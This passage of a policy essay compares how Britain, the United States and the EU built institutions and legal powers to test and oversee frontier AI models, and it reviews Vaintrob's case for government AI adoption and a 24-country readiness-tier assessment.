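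Britain has the same weakness, although ministers have treated AISI better. On 24 July 2026 they moved responsibility for it to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, and announced this in one sentence near the end of a press release, *AI to power change at the heart of government*. AISI now shares an office with a new AI Taskforce, separate from the 2023 one. The new taskforce's job is to use AI for growth and spread it through public services. Being near the prime minister may explain why AISI's warning about self-improving AI got such a fast response in November. The move also puts AISI's testers beside colleagues who want quick adoption. A later prime minister could move or close the institute just as easily.

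Silence may be the most damaging of these problems because outsiders can't tell what they are missing. ABC News compares the centre with the American road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. The AI centre also tests models, but no law requires companies to listen to it.

AISI's access to models was also easy to interrupt. After the 17-day interruption in autumn 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that the institute can't take early access for granted and should build up other work. They point to Inspect, AISI's free software for testing models, which the American institute and several other national institutes already use. They also want AISI to do more research on verifying what AI companies and AI agents have done. Foreign governments couldn't take this work away from Britain, but it wouldn't show before release whether a new model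 is dangerous.

Writing the American centre into law would protect it from some of this. Bullock told Transformer that under the House bill the science committee approved in June, the centre could do "something similar to what they're really doing but maybe a little bit better". A broader discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for the centre, move it out of the standards agency NIST and have it license private auditors. Frontier companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. The draft would also override state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats could accept, which all but ended its chances in this Congress.

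Legislation protects a body's existence and powers fairly well, but its budget and staff much less. CISA has a statute and still lost about 1,000 of its 3,400 staff in a year. Laws can also lapse, as the one on sharing information about cyber threats did for six weeks when its term ran out.

### The slower route and the reply from those who would wait

The EU took longer than Britain, but the Commission has all four kinds of legal power over general-purpose models, and these don't depend on companies' willingness to cooperate. AISI learned a lot in the meantime, however. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, note that AISI's first trends report, in December 2025, drew on evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems. The EU couldn't require access to any such system until eight months later, and it seems to have sent only letters since. If a dangerous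 model had appeared in 2024 or 2025, Britain's arrangement would have been much more useful than the EU's.

People who favor waiting can read the evidence differently. The EU wrote its high-risk rules early and then had to postpone them, as these people would have predicted. The slow American search for new encryption methods gave researchers time to break two of the candidates. Those who favor waiting can also see an advantage in a government being able to rename or close an institute without a law, because the danger may fade. They can fairly object, too, that the table measures months rather than harm. It shows that Estonia took 26 months to get its legal power and that the United States has taken more than 364 without finishing, but not which country lost more to cyberattacks.

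These are good arguments against early bans and detailed product rules, but weaker ones against a right to see information and run tests. Such a right burdens companies much less than a ban, and a parliament can repeal it if it proves useless. It also supplies the knowledge that makes waiting worthwhile. In the Arlund example, a year's delay had value only if the government learned something from it. California is a partial model because it dropped the power to order shutdowns but kept the duty to report.

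The strongest objection to giving governments an early power to require information is that it may discourage voluntary cooperation. Nobody can test this yet, because the Commission's powers are four months old and the American reporting duty of 2024 ended too soon to show much. Anthropic and OpenAI did, however, sign their testing agreements with the American institute while that duty was in force.

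### What current proposals rest on

Britain's new AI Taskforce relies on one condition, sponsorship from the top of government. Its chair, Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, reports directly to the prime minister. The announcement cites the Covid-19 Vaccines Taskforce as proof of what "an empowered unit, with clear accountability to the Prime Minister" can do. But the Vaccines Taskforce had other advantages. Companies wanted to sell vaccines, the government wanted to buy them, and the pandemic was killing people. Companies can't be expected to be as enthusiastic about a unit that has to look for faults in their products.

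The Institute for Government, a London think tank, published *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* in December 2026. The paper also covers what Andy Burnham's government can do about the risks of AI. It takes those risks as given and starts from readiness, so it belongs to the debate about capacity rather than the older one about whether AI is dangerous.

Another proposal is that governments should use more AI themselves. Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, that the American government should start early, for three reasons. Officials will need AI to keep up with problems that AI creates. Democratic institutions will lose influence if companies and other groups use much better tools than they do. And a government that delays may adopt AI in a hurry during a crisis, with less testing and less choice of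 supplier.

The argument depends on the gap in AI adoption between government and industry growing. Vaintrob cited evidence that private job adverts were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and that the Defense Department held 70–90% of federal AI contracts, leaving few for civilian agencies. Civilian agencies were also adopting AI faster, reporting more than twice as many uses in 2024 as in 2023. Vaintrob accepts that the gap might not widen if AI progress stalled or adoption became a national priority.

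AISI found that the length of cyber task an AI system could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and later found that it was doubling in under five. The same delay puts officials further behind when the doubling is faster. If their AI system were 16 months out of date, it could complete tasks a quarter as long as the newest system can if the doubling time is eight months, and about a ninth as long if it is five.

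Using AI and overseeing it are different abilities, however. A benefits office that uses AI assistants is no better at finding out whether a new model can help someone make a weapon. But both abilities require some of the same staff, and Vaintrob's recommendations on staffing are much like the conditions that helped AISI: higher pay for technical specialists, faster hiring and security clearance, and proper funding for NIST. Vaintrob also suggests preparing emergency teams of outside experts who could join the government in a crisis. People would then be ready to act when a crisis drew attention, as they were when the Colonial Pipeline attack quickly led to an order.

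Vaintrob describes several risks of government AI adoption. People who control a government's AI systems might use them to influence its decisions, agencies might deploy unreliable systems, and rival countries might speed up in response. A government could also come to depend on the companies it is supposed to supervise. Gradual adoption with skilled staff reduces these risks, so hiring should come before large contracts. Vaintrob also warns that agencies drop burdensome safeguards in a crisis, and recommends a few strong safeguards that are easy to follow.

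### Readiness tiers for 24 countries

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* is the first in a planned annual series from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. Its readiness assessment is the broadest recent comparison of how prepared countries are for AI risks. Researchers looked for public evidence on 130 yes-or-no facts about each country, such as whether it has a national AI safety institute. They grouped these facts into 22 indicators and rated each country on every indicator, from S (the highest tier) to D.

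Fixed rules decide the tier. On incident reporting, for example, a country reaches tier A only if it has an official channel for reports, a legal duty to report, and a published record since 2024 of officials receiving or handling an actual incident. Tier S also requires arrangements for sharing the information and one further condition. Qiao and colleagues treat S and A as "relatively stable arrangements":

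| Indicator | Share of countries in tier S or A |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Coordinating bodies and dedicated regulators | More than half |
| Red-teaming, system tests and safety audits | Under 40% |
| Incident reporting | About a quarter |
| Controls on deployment | About a fifth |

Countries have generally built institutions before they could test models or control their release. This matches the order of the lags in the cross-case table, but the two aren't fully independent because both include Britain and the United States.

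The assessment has several strengths. The researchers based their judgements on primary documents and didn't count the adoption of a rule as proof that anyone had carried it out. They also chose not to add the tiers into a total or rank the countries, which would have implied more precision than they had.

A tier is still a poor guide to whether a country could handle a crisis, because most of the underlying facts are about whether something exists, not how large or good it is. One is whether a country has public, dedicated funding for AI governance, and the American centre's $10 million and AISI's £66 million would both count. Another is whether a national safety institute exists, and the American one would count even though it had stopped publishing and had no permanent head.

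The tiers also rate whole countries, not only their governments. Test results that a company publishes about its own models count towards its country's tier, so work by OpenAI and Anthropic can raise the United States' tier even though US officials had no part in it. France, Germany and Italy all receive credit for the same EU laws. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence, and they chose countries partly for how much information was available, so governments that publish little may look unprepared or be left out.

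Many of the institutions involved are Chinese, and the contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei. Published rules leave little room to favour a country when assigning tiers, but someone still had to choose which 130 facts to include. The assessment also leaves out military uses of AI.

The tiers don't include start dates, so a single edition can't be used to measure a lag. A series of editions could give a rough measure. If the researchers apply the same rules every year, a country's move from tier B to tier A will show, to within about 12 months, when it gained an arrangement. That is accurate enough for legal powers, which have typically taken seven or eight years, but not for an institute that opens three months after a speech.
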